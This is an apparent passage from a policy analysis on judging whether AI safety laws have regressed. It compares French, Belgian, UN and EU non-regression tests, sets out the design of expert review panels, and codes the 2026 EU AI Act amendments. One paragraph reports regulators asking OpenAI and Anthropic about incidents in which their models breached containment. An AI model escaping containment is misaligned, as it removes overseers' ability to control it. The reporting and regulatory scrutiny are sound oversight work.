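The limits on a reduction seem to matter more than the reason for it. A law lecturer interviewed in Public Sénat's *Projet de loi d'urgence agricole* (2026) says that France's Conseil constitutionnel accepted the economic reasons for bringing back banned pesticides in both 2020 and 2025, but struck down the 2025 measure as unbalanced. According to La Gazette France's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide la quasi-totalité de la loi d'urgence*, the Conseil upheld a narrower version in August 2026 and added that an exemption counts as refused if the health agency doesn't decide on it within two months.

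The Sénat's *Projet de loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026) sets out the conditions for these exemptions. Those conditions could be adapted for a state that wants to suspend an AI safety duty.

| Condition for using the pesticide | Equivalent for an AI duty |
|---|---|
| A serious threat to production of a named crop | A specific problem, such as a regulator that can supervise only 60 of 100 covered models |
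| No adequate alternative | Reasons why the state can't hire staff, charge developers a fee or test the riskiest models first |
| A research plan for finding alternatives | A dated plan for restoring the duty |
| On the latest science, no significant health risk and no serious, irreversible harm to the environment | Recent tests of the exempted models, with open-weight models excluded |
| One year, renewable twice, ending early if a condition fails | The same |
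| A public report every year | The same |

### Belgian, UN and EU employment tests

Under Belgium's standstill doctrine, the legislature may not significantly reduce the existing level of protection without reasons of general interest. The Constitutional Court derives this rule from Article 23 of the constitution, which covers social rights and the right to a healthy environment. The government doesn't have to defend trivial changes, but small cuts can accumulate. If a state removed 5 per cent of covered models from its list each year and no single cut counted as significant, the list would shrink by about 40 per cent in ten years. A reviewer using this test should therefore add up all the cuts since the last policy that clearly counted as progress.

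The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors a 1966 covenant that requires states to realise social rights progressively. In GNHRE's *Commentaire de Principe de Strasbourg no. 32 (iv)*, the lawyer Michel Prieur argues that this duty limits a state's freedom to go backwards. He sees the same idea in the Paris Agreement's references to progression, and concludes that progress in environmental law must be irreversible. The committee, however, allows a state to take a deliberately retrogressive measure if it proves that it carefully considered all the alternatives and made full use of its available resources.

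In its general comment on social security (2008), the committee lists what it will examine, including whether the people affected took part in the decision, whether the measure will have lasting effects and whether anyone independent reviewed it. The condition about resources would be useful for AI policy. A rich state that raised its threshold because its regulator was short of staff would have to explain why it didn't hire more people.

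The EU's employment directives use an overall test. The framework agreement on fixed-term work, which a 1999 directive put into effect, has a clause stating that implementing the agreement is not a valid ground for reducing workers' "general level of protection". In *Angelidaki* (2009), the EU Court of Justice held that this clause covers a reduction only if it is large enough to affect the national rules on fixed-term contracts as a whole. *Sorge* (2010) concerned a change in Italian law that no longer required employers to name the absent worker in a replacement's contract. The court held that the clause allowed this change if other safeguards made up for the loss or if it affected only a limited category of workers.

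The clause applies only to cuts connected with implementing the agreement. In *Mangold* (2005), Germany had allowed employers to freely use fixed-term contracts for workers from age 60, then lowered the age to 58 and later to 52. The court found that Germany did this to encourage the employment of older people, so the clause didn't forbid it. The court still ruled against the law because it discriminated by age. Copying this clause into an AI treaty would leave a large gap, because a state could nearly always claim a domestic reason for cutting its policy.

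### Article 2(13) of the AI Act

The EU has written a test of its own into the AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added Article 2(13). It concerns high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Commission may limit specific requirements of the AI Act for such a system only where two conditions are both met:

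- the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement it would replace
- the limitation "does not reduce the overall level of protection" that the AI Act provides

Suppose the AI Act requires the maker of a medical device to manage risks and keep automatic logs, and the law on medical devices has an equally strict rule on managing risks but none on logs. The Commission could stop applying the AI Act's rule on managing risks, but not its rule on logs. Even a stricter risk-management rule in the device law would not make up for the lack of a rule on logs, because each requirement is compared with its own replacement.

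The overall-level condition covers losses that this comparison could miss. For example, the two risk-management rules might be equally strict on paper, but the medical device authority might be limited to smaller fines or have no staff who understand AI. The wording "health, safety *or* fundamental rights" might also let a product law qualify because it protects patients' health equally well, even if it does less to prevent discrimination. The overall-level condition should rule that out, though the Commission and the courts have not yet interpreted it.

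Article 2(13) doesn't assign a burden of proof. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned, and must satisfy itself that both conditions are met. Anyone who challenged its decision would normally have to show it was wrong, because EU courts presume EU acts are lawful.

The European Union also says in the regulation's introductory recitals that measures are needed to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". A reviewer should check whether the level of protection is maintained, especially because the same regulation postpones the duties for high-risk systems. Article 2(13) does not apply to the compute threshold for general-purpose models, but its wording could be adapted for a treaty.

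### Clause by clause or overall

A clause-by-clause test reliably finds losses but can block a sensible trade-off. Suppose a state drops a yearly security audit of AI developers and shortens the deadline for reporting accidents from 15 days to one. A clause-by-clause test would count the dropped audit as a loss. Under an overall test, the state could argue that faster reports make up for it. But the audit was meant to prevent model theft, and a report arrives only after an accident. An overall test works well only if someone can compare such different benefits, which was also the difficulty with weighted scores.

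The best approach is probably to look for losses clause by clause and then let the state offer a replacement for any protection that was lost. The replacement should be new, apply to the same models and protect against the same danger. An outside test of a developer's security could meet these conditions as a replacement for the audit, but faster accident reports could not.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, which is common in AI because developers and governments hold most of the test results.

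| Test | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| French non-regression principle | The file must show that the change narrows protection, and the government then has to prove harmlessness or equivalent protection |
| Belgian standstill | The challenger has to show a significant reduction, and the government has to give reasons of general interest |
| UN covenant | The state has to justify any deliberately retrogressive measure |
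| EU employment clause | The clause doesn't say, and the national court checks whether the general level has fallen |
| Article 2(13) | The Commission has to establish both conditions, and a later challenger normally has to show an error |

The French division of the burden of proof seems fair for an AI agreement. A reviewer can use the coverage set to show that duties no longer apply to models they once covered, but only the state can obtain the evidence that this does no harm. If the state doesn't produce that evidence by a set date, the reviewer should treat the loss as unjustified, much as the French health agency's silence counts as a refusal.

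### A threshold raised because the models were harmless

Suppose a state raises its threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the number of covered models falls from 100 to 60. Its safety institute has tested 30 of the 40 models no longer covered and found none of them dangerous. The other ten are untested, and three of those have open weights. The state says that its regulator has enough staff for only 60 models. No other law requires tests, and the regulator can't choose to cover a model below the threshold.

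| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| French principle | Not excused | The exemption covers untested and future models |
| Belgian standstill | Probably excused | Concentrating scarce staff on the largest models is a plausible reason of general interest |
| UN covenant | Not excused unless the state has studied the alternatives | It could charge developers a fee and hire more staff |
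| EU employment clause | The clause wouldn't apply | The state acted because of a staff shortage, not to implement the treaty |
| Article 2(13), adapted to AI models | Not excused | No other law gives equivalent protection |

The absence of dangerous models among the 30 tested is weaker evidence than it looks. If 9.5 per cent of all models of this size were dangerous, a random sample of 30 would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing none. At that rate, the ten untested models would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous model. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out a rate of 9.5 per cent. The institute may also have chosen models that were easy to test, in which case the results are even weaker evidence about the other ten.

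The new threshold would also exempt every future model below it, and the institute's results will go out of date as training methods improve.

A narrower change would have a much better chance of passing the French test. The state could keep the threshold at 10^25 and exempt the 30 tested models by name for one year, except any with open weights. The exemption would end early if new tests found a danger, and developers would have to notify the regulator before modifying an exempted model. If all 30 qualified, the regulator would have to supervise 70 models, ten more than the state says it can manage, so it would need to hire more staff or test the riskiest models first.

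In both cases, the reviewer should still record a regression on the trigger and note beside it whether the regression is excused. The entry for the general rise would be "regression, not excused", and the entry for the narrower exemption would be "regression, excused for one year".

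## Setting up an expert panel to give the verdict

A single reviewer can judge an easy case, such as a law that cuts its fines and changes nothing else. A panel helps most when the rules don't settle the verdict. If each policy is stronger on some dimensions, dominance gives no ranking, and someone has to decide whether a core dimension has weakened and whether a new protection replaces a lost one. People may also disagree about what a threshold was for, as they do with the EU's compute threshold.

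Several reviewers also tend to make fewer mistakes than one. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. The gain disappears if they share a source of error, for instance if they all rely on a list from the state that leaves out some models.

### What the panel may decide

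A treaty could have a panel report facts, rate a policy or decide whether it has regressed. The bodies that already review climate, financial and AI policy mostly do not decide whether a policy has regressed.

Under the rules that UNFCCC parties adopted in December 2018 for the Paris Agreement, a team of technical experts reviews each party's progress report. The team checks the report against the reporting guidelines, considers whether the party is carrying out and achieving its nationally determined contribution, and identifies improvements. The rules forbid it to make political judgments. They also forbid it to review:

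- the "adequacy or appropriateness" of the contribution itself, of the party's description of it, or of the indicators the party chose for tracking it
- the adequacy of the party's domestic actions
- the adequacy of the support the party gives to other countries
- a developing country's decision to use the flexibility that the rules offer it, or whether it could have managed without

A team can therefore report that a country is missing its emissions target, but not that the target was too easy. The rules don't expressly stop it from noting that a new target is lower than the old one. But comparing a pledge with its predecessor isn't one of its tasks, and calling the new pledge a regression would come very close to reviewing its adequacy. The restriction predates the Paris Agreement, as UNFCCC (2013) rules for reviewing developing countries' reports already excluded discussion of whether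 domestic policies were appropriate. If an AI treaty copied the Paris review, no one would have the job of applying its progression rule.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and members from other countries assess how well each country meets them. They rate technical compliance, which means having the laws that FATF's 40 Recommendations call for, separately from effectiveness, which they judge on 11 outcomes. A FATF glossary lists the effectiveness levels as high, substantial, moderate and low.

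Separate ratings would suit AI policy. South Korea's AI Basic Act might rate fairly well as law but poorly on effectiveness while the government suspends fines. But the FATF compares a country with a common standard, not with its own past. If a rating fell from substantial to moderate, readers could infer that the country had slipped, but part of the fall might come from the FATF's 2022 change in methodology. Poor results can have serious consequences, because the FATF publicly lists countries with major weaknesses and foreign banks tend to treat those countries more cautiously.

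The EU AI Act's scientific panel can't declare a policy weaker either. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a "qualified alert". Under the Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must concern a model that the panel suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level or of meeting the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model, requesting measures or designating it as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

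If the Commission raised the compute threshold, the panel could advise against it and then send alerts about dangerous models that no longer exceeded the threshold. The alerts could repair some of the loss, one model at a time, but the AI Office may close any alert without acting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules, requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

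The UN's scientific panel on AI has a broader subject and less power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's 40 members to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The panel could describe research showing that governments had weakened their rules, but its mandate doesn't include reviewing individual states. Governments discuss the report at an annual dialogue but don't have to act on it. The mandate also excludes military AI, so a treaty panel with the same limit couldn't tell whether a state had widened its exemption for defence.

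A panel under a progression rule needs a mandate to say whether each dimension rose, fell or can't be ranked, and then to apply the treaty's rule to reach a finding. None of these bodies has that mandate. The panel needn't advise the state on what policy to adopt, and other governments can decide how to respond to the finding.

Some governments will object that experts would be making value judgments. This is fair if the panel has to decide how many lost inspections a new test makes up for. The objection is weaker if governments have already agreed on the dimensions, the floors and what a threshold tracks when the law doesn't specify it, because the panel is then applying their choices. Where those choices don't produce an answer, the panel should report "not comparable" and leave the trade-off to governments.

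### Selection and independence

The existing bodies choose their experts in different ways.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Length of service | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris review teams | The secretariat, from a roster of experts nominated mainly by parties | One review | The same team can't review a party twice in a row; one lead reviewer comes from a developed country and one from a developing country |
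| EU scientific panel | The Commission, after a public call | Two years, renewable | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declarations of interest |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | No more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees; disclosure of conflicts |

The EU panel's arrangement works for advising the Commission but would be unsuitable for judging EU policy. The Commission appoints the members, chooses the chair on the panel's recommendation, decides whether to renew appointments and supplies the secretariat. A member who found that the EU's policy was weaker than the one it replaced would depend on the Commission for another term. A single longer term would remove that dependence.

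Reviewers from other governments can still have conflicts of interest. A reviewer may go easy on a close ally, or on a country that will soon review the reviewer's own. The Paris Agreement's rules require experts to serve in a personal capacity, which helps, though their home governments may still employ them. An AI treaty could let states nominate people to a roster and have the secretariat draw five names by lot for each review. The draw would exclude nationals of the state under review and anyone who works for that state.

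This would mainly sacrifice local knowledge. A trial review under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty (WHO FCTC) gave each country a main reviewer from its own region and a second reviewer from another. An AI policy panel could instead hear from a non-voting lawyer who knows the country's legal system. The Paris rules call for at least one team member, if possible, who is fluent in a language of the party under review. Fluency also matters when a verdict may depend on the wording of a clause.

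AI companies could also capture the panel. The EU rule against jobs and contracts applies only during a member's term of office, so someone could leave an AI company shortly before joining the panel. Members must declare any interest that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of their close relatives. A treaty could add a waiting period of a year or two and bar anyone who owns shares in a developer that the policy covers.

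Stricter rules would shrink the already small pool of experts. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that the UN panel found most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU's, according to the European Commission. The panel giving the verdict could let company engineers explain how a test works without letting them vote.

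A member's public opinions are harder to deal with, because excluding everyone who has taken a position on AI policy would leave hardly anyone qualified. For example, the experts who chaired the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have asked the Commission to update its compute threshold. They could still judge fairly whether a new threshold covers fewer models. If the threshold's purpose were in dispute, however, a critic would have reason to doubt their neutrality, and it would be safer to replace them for that case.

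### Access to evidence

A panel can't compile a coverage set without information from developers and governments, though it can compare two maximum fines by reading the laws. Under the Paris rules, a review team may request more information, and the party under review should make every reasonable effort to supply it within two weeks. The party can mark information as confidential if it explains why, and the team then can't publish it.

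The EU panel has a harder time getting information about a developer. At least a third of its members, 20 of the 60, must agree before the rapporteur, the member leading a task, can request it. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see them. The other 57 members could then have to vote on an alert without having seen evidence behind it.

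In autumn 2026 the AI Act's scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every such incident, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards.

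A panel of five could give every voting member the same confidential file. It could publish the number of models no longer subject to duties and describe their capabilities in general terms, while withholding trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If the state refused to provide test results, the panel could apply the burden of proof and treat the loss of duties as unjustified. It should still decide from the public evidence whether any duties were lost, because a refusal doesn't prove that a law covers fewer models.

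### A timetable

Under the Paris rules, the secretariat and the party agree on a review week at least 14 weeks ahead. The review team sends its preliminary questions at least four weeks before that week. After the review week, the team has two months to write a draft, the party has one month to comment, and the team has another month to finish. That comes to about seven and a half months, and the rules set a limit of 12 months. Some developing countries may take three months to comment instead of one.

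Other reviews have taken longer. The trial review under the tobacco treaty took 18 months, partly because of the pandemic. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds during a 12-month review and by about four-fifths during an 18-month one. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* page warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

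A late verdict can still be correct, because the panel compares both policies on the day the state adopted the new one. But it arrives after developers have released more models and the government has moved on to other business. The panel could reduce the delay by issuing its findings in two parts. The first would cover only the legal texts and could take six weeks, enough time to identify a lower fine or a missing duty. The panel would then have another four months to list the covered models and examine the state's reasons.

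Requests for more information are a common loophole in short deadlines. For example, the AI Office must process an alert from the EU panel within two weeks, but if it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. A treaty should let the state or the panel pause the deadline only once, and for a fixed number of days.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

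If two reviewers often reach different verdicts on the same policy, the result depends on who happened to be on the panel. Before the first real case, the secretariat could have every expert on the roster independently judge the same set of past policy changes. New York's two versions of the RAISE Act would be a good practice case.

The share of cases on which reviewers agree can make them look more reliable than they are. Suppose two reviewers judge whether each of 100 policy changes reduced testing duties. Both find a reduction in 5 cases, and neither does in 85. The first reviewer alone finds one in 5 cases, and the second alone in the other 5. They agree on 90 of the 100 cases, but much of this agreement comes from the fact that most of the changes did not reduce testing duties.

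A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer finds a fall 10 per cent of the time. If they assigned verdicts at random at that rate, they would agree with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Their actual agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 15 changes that at least one reviewer called a fall, they agreed on only 5. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure for any number of reviewers, recommends relying on data only when his measure is at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

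The measure should also give more weight to larger disagreements. Two reviewers disagree more if one says testing duties became stronger and the other says they became weaker than if one of them says "no change". Weighted kappa can account for this, but "not comparable" is not on the scale from weaker to stronger, so the secretariat should report disagreements about it separately.

Research on coding political texts suggests caution about relying on a panel's verdict. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, tested a scheme that assigns each statement in a party manifesto to one of 56 policy categories or to none. They asked trained coders to code the same sample texts, then compared the results with each other and with the scheme's official coding. They found serious and systemic misclassification and recommended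 a much simpler scheme. Laws are usually more precise than manifestos, so legal reviewers may agree more often, but they also have to judge how clauses interact.

If agreement on practice cases is low, the secretariat can find out which levels the reviewers confuse and rewrite the descriptions. Training also helps. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement must complete a course before they join a team, and lead reviewers meet every year to discuss consistency. The UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions 3rd BTR LRs meeting 2026* (2026) still includes consistency across parties among the lead reviewers' tasks. High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may all have learned the same mistake in training.

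### How the vote can change the verdict

Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the UN panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding in its report (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That rule makes sense for a summary of the science, but in a verdict on one state it would give a single reviewer friendly to that state something close to a veto. The EU panel needs a simple majority of its members (31 of 60) to issue an alert, and a third to request information. A lower threshold for requests seems reasonable, since they don't accuse anyone.

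Majority voting has its own problem. Suppose a treaty says a policy has regressed if either its scope narrowed or its testing duties weakened, and three reviewers examine a new law.

| | Did scope fall? | Did testing duties fall? | Did the policy regress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

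The panel reaches opposite verdicts depending on what it votes on, even though each reviewer is consistent. If it votes on each dimension, it finds by two to one that scope didn't narrow, and by two to one that testing duties didn't weaken, so the policy passes. If it votes only on the conclusion, it finds by two to one that the policy regressed.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen when several judges decide a case together. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) considered voting rules that accept any set of consistent individual judgments, give every member equal influence and treat every question in the same way. They proved that no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments when the questions are logically connected in ways like these.

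Voting by dimension treats the questions unequally, because the panel votes on scope and testing duties but derives the conclusion from the treaty's definition. Voting only on the conclusion leaves the panel's collective judgment incomplete, because the panel finds that the policy regressed but doesn't agree on a finding about which part did.

The choice also affects how often the panel makes mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer judges any one dimension correctly 80 per cent of the time, that errors are independent, and that a fall on any dimension counts as a regression.

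| True situation | Three reviewers find a regression, voting by dimension | Three reviewers find a regression, voting by conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, neither fell | 20% | 30% |
| Two dimensions, one fell | 91% | 93% |
| Four dimensions, none fell | 36% | 63% |
| Four dimensions, one fell | 93% | 97% |

If three reviewers each assess four dimensions and then vote on the overall conclusion, they would wrongly find that a state had regressed in 63 per cent of cases where nothing had fallen. A mistake on any one dimension leads a reviewer to find a regression, and two reviewers can outvote the third even if their mistakes concern different dimensions. Voting on each dimension separately cuts the false findings to 36 per cent while missing only a few more real regressions. That is still far too many, so a treaty would need more accurate reviewers or a larger panel.

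Voting by dimension is probably the better rule, especially since a state can't correct a regression if the panel hasn't agreed where it is. But reviewers can manipulate the vote. Suppose reviewer A believes that scope fell but testing duties didn't. A could still vote that testing duties fell, forming a majority with B on testing, and the panel would find a regression. A treaty can discourage this by requiring reviewers to submit written findings, with the clause and evidence for each, before they see how the others voted.

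If voting dimension by dimension gives a different result from counting the reviewers' overall verdicts, the panel should discuss the case once more. Two reviewers may be describing the same loss in different ways. For example, if the new law exempts small models from testing, one may record narrower scope and the other weaker testing duties. They can then agree on which dimension the loss belongs to, and the panel can vote again. If the results still differ, the verdict by dimension should stand, with a note that two of the three reviewers thought the policy had regressed.

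### Publication and the state's right of reply

Under the Paris rules, the state can comment on a draft before the team completes its report. The team must consider the comments but doesn't have to accept them. The secretariat publishes the final report, and other parties can then send the state written questions and discuss its answers with it in a session open to observers. The secretariat publishes the questions, the answers and a recording.

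An AI panel could follow most of this procedure. A state should be able to comment before the verdict becomes public, because it may know that another statute still requires a test the panel thought had disappeared. The panel should publish the state's comments beside its report, omitting only confidential details, and explain any change it made in response. Readers could then see whether the state had corrected an error or merely put pressure on the panel.

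The EU panel's rules contain an exception that a treaty should avoid. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions unless doing so would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". A government under review could claim that publishing almost any embarrassing verdict would harm its strategic interests. The treaty should let a state ask the panel to remove particular facts from an opinion, but never the verdict on a dimension.

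Publishing individual votes would help outsiders check for bias, but it could expose reviewers to retaliation from their own governments. The secretariat could publish the vote count and written reasons for each dimension without names, then release the names several years later. People may still guess who wrote what on a panel of only five, so the treaty should also bar states from withdrawing their nominees once a review has begun.

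## Two complete comparisons: the EU from 2024 to 2026 and the United States from 2023 to 2026

The EU has amended its AI Act once, so the baseline is easy to find and the hard part is ranking the changes. The United States revoked its main policy on frontier AI in January 2025 and has since adopted two voluntary ones. The result of the US comparison depends mainly on which baseline is chosen and whether promises count.

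### The EU: texts and dates

The old policy is the AI Act as adopted in 2024, and the new one is the Act as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. No other version came between them, so the 2024 text is the immediate predecessor, the strongest earlier policy and the first pledge. It is also the "no change" baseline, because it had no end date.

Most of the amendments concern high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Broadly, a system is high-risk if its purpose falls in a listed area, such as hiring, or if it is a safety component of a product that has its own EU safety law. Under the 2024 text, the duties for listed uses would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. Neither set of duties had started when legislators adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, so the reviewer needs a second comparison date after 2 August 2028, when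 both sets will have started under either version of the law.

### Coding the amendments

The directions in this table come from the amending text that the European Union published, read against the 2024 Act.

| Change | Dimension | Direction | Where two careful coders could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | Testing | Down for 16 and 12 months | A coder who counts only duties already in force sees no loss on the day of adoption |
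| The exemption for systems already on the market has a later cut-off | Scope | Down | How much redesign counts as a "significant" change |
| Narrower definition of a safety component | Trigger | Down or unchanged | Whether it cuts the old definition or clarifies it |
| Machinery moves to a list of products that the high-risk requirements don't reach directly | Scope | Down | Whether machinery law supplies equivalent requirements |
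| Simpler paperwork for small and mid-sized firms | Testing | Slightly down or unchanged | Whether shorter documents still let an authority check the tests |
| Lower maximum fines for "small mid-cap" firms | Enforcement | Down | Little room for dispute |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Scope | Up | Whether other laws already prevented the same harm |
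| Wider powers for the AI Office | Enforcement | Up | How much of this only moves powers from national authorities |
| Softer duty to train staff in using AI | None of the four | Down | Whether to leave it out of the verdict |

The delay is the change that most clearly weakens the Act. The 2024 version would have required providers of new hiring tools to test them against the Act's requirements from August 2026, but the amended version postpones this until December 2027.

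Some high-risk systems that reach the market during that delay will stay exempt after it ends, because the amended Act also sets a later cut-off for exemptions. Both versions exempt high-risk systems that reached the market before a set date, unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act set that date at 2 August 2026, and the amended Act moves it to the day the relevant duties start.

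| A hiring tool that reaches the market in | 2024 Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Exempt unless significantly changed | Exempt unless significantly changed |
| January 2027 | Must comply | Exempt unless significantly changed |
| January 2028 | Must comply | Must comply |

An employer could keep using the January 2027 tool for years after the duties began. The exemption ends only for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 under either version. For AI in products, the cut-off moves by two years, but the duties move by only one.

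The new definition of a safety component is harder to code. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Union explains in the recitals that the old definition lacked clarity and risked making too many systems high-risk. One coder could accept that the new wording only states what the old one meant, while another could reply that providers would have had to treat some systems as high-risk under the old wording and no longer do. They could settle it by going through a list of real products. Software that predicts which floor a lift's passengers want would probably no longer count as a safety component, but software that controls the lift's brakes still would.

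The Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machines, but the regulation that made this change also amends the EU's machinery law, so the reviewer has to read that law too. If it requires equivalent tests from the same date, the requirements have moved from one law to another. If it doesn't, or if the tests depend on rules that nobody has written yet, the reviewer should record a loss and check again later.

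Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. For most breaches, the 2024 Act set their maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum is now the lower of the two, so for a company with a turnover of €100 million it falls from €15 million to €3 million.

The bans are a real gain, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not market a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator with good filters can therefore comply even if a determined user sometimes gets round them. A deployer violates the bans only if it uses a system to make such material. According to the recitals, providers may still develop the underlying technical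 ability.

The change to staff training shows a limit of the four dimensions. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the amended Act, they need only take measures that support such understanding, and they needn't guarantee any particular level. The original duty had applied since February 2025, so people lost some protection on the day the amendments took effect. A reviewer who leaves this change out of the ranking should still list it.

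### The AI Office's new powers

The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise AI systems, such as many chatbots, that are built by the developer of the general-purpose model they run on. The amended Act makes the Office the only authority for these systems and also gives it authority over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions remain for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and courts, among others.

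For the systems it oversees, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to explain a system or keep data, appoint outside auditors, and make a company's promises binding. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. A company that takes in €100 million a day could owe up to €150 million after 30 days.

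National authorities held many of these powers before, so the change partly transfers existing powers. A transfer can still increase protection if the new authority is more likely to act, since a small country may have no one able to investigate a large AI developer. But it can reduce protection if the new authority is overloaded. A national authority that suspects a breach can now ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

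The amended Act also requires that the Office receive "adequate resources". This looks like an increase only on paper, because the text includes no staffing or funding figures. The reviewer should record the duty but wait for a budget before counting it as a real increase.

In August 2026 the AI Office sent its first requests for information, which are evidence that it has begun to act. But the Office's power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and the August 2026 start of fines for those developers, both come from the 2024 Act. A reviewer who compares enforcement in 2025 with enforcement in late 2026 could therefore credit the amendments with a change that was going to happen anyway.

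### Rules for frontier models alone

The amending regulation doesn't change Articles 51 to 55 of the Act, which contain the 10^25 FLOP presumption and the developers' duties, or the fines in Article 101. The two versions would therefore put the same models under the same duties on any given day, despite the pressure to raise the threshold.

The EU also made a small change to Article 56(6). The 2024 text allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The new text removes that power but keeps the Commission's duty to assess the codes and publish the result. A strict coder would record this as a loss on enforcement, but another could ignore it because the Act's duties bind every developer, whether or not it has signed the code.

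Coders could also disagree on whether the AI Office's new powers count here. The powers concern AI systems, and most of the Act's rules for an ordinary chatbot cover transparency and prohibited uses, not catastrophic risk. But the Office may use what it collects for any purpose of the Act, so an inspection of a chatbot could produce evidence about the model behind it. It seems reasonable to count a small gain on enforcement, with a note that the Office has not yet used the powers this way.

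Coders might also disagree about the compute threshold. A coder who thinks the threshold tracks capability could say that the Commission has failed in its duty under Article 51(3) to lower it. That criticism would apply under both versions of the Act, since the amendments did not change the duty.

### The EU verdicts

| Rule | Whole Act | Frontier-model safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Not comparable | Equal if neither small change to enforcement counts, stronger if only the AI Office's powers count, not comparable if both do |
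| Floors on trigger and testing | Fails | Meets both floors |
| Weighted score | Positive, negative or undecided, depending on the coding | At or near zero |

For the whole Act, the verdict of "not comparable" holds under any reasonable coding, because the delay is a loss, the new bans are a gain, and no one can interpret the text in a way that removes either. The verdict also holds if we compare duties already in force rather than enacted duties. On 27 July 2026 the staff-training duty had become weaker and the AI Office's powers stronger. A reviewer who leaves out staff training would see only the gain on that date, but by December 2026 they would also see a loss, because the high-risk duties would have applied under the old version.

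The finding of failure on floors is nearly as certain, because the January 2027 hiring tool does not have to be tested even at the later comparison date. That finding would change only if a treaty left testing duties out of the core.

Suppose three coders agree that testing fell by one level and enforcement rose by one, and each weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Together, these two changes could raise the weighted score, lower it or leave it the same, depending on the weights.

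| Coder's view | Scope | Trigger | Testing | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bans outweigh the losses of scope, and the safety-component definition is narrower | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| The losses of scope outweigh the bans, and the definition is narrower | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| The bans outweigh the losses of scope, and the definition is only clearer | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +0.1 to +0.5 |

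The second coder would call the amended Act weaker and the third would call it stronger, whichever permitted set of weights they used. Both read the same text carefully, but they disagree about whether a ban on abusive images makes up for the lost requirements for machines. That is a value judgment, which no weighting of the four dimensions can settle.

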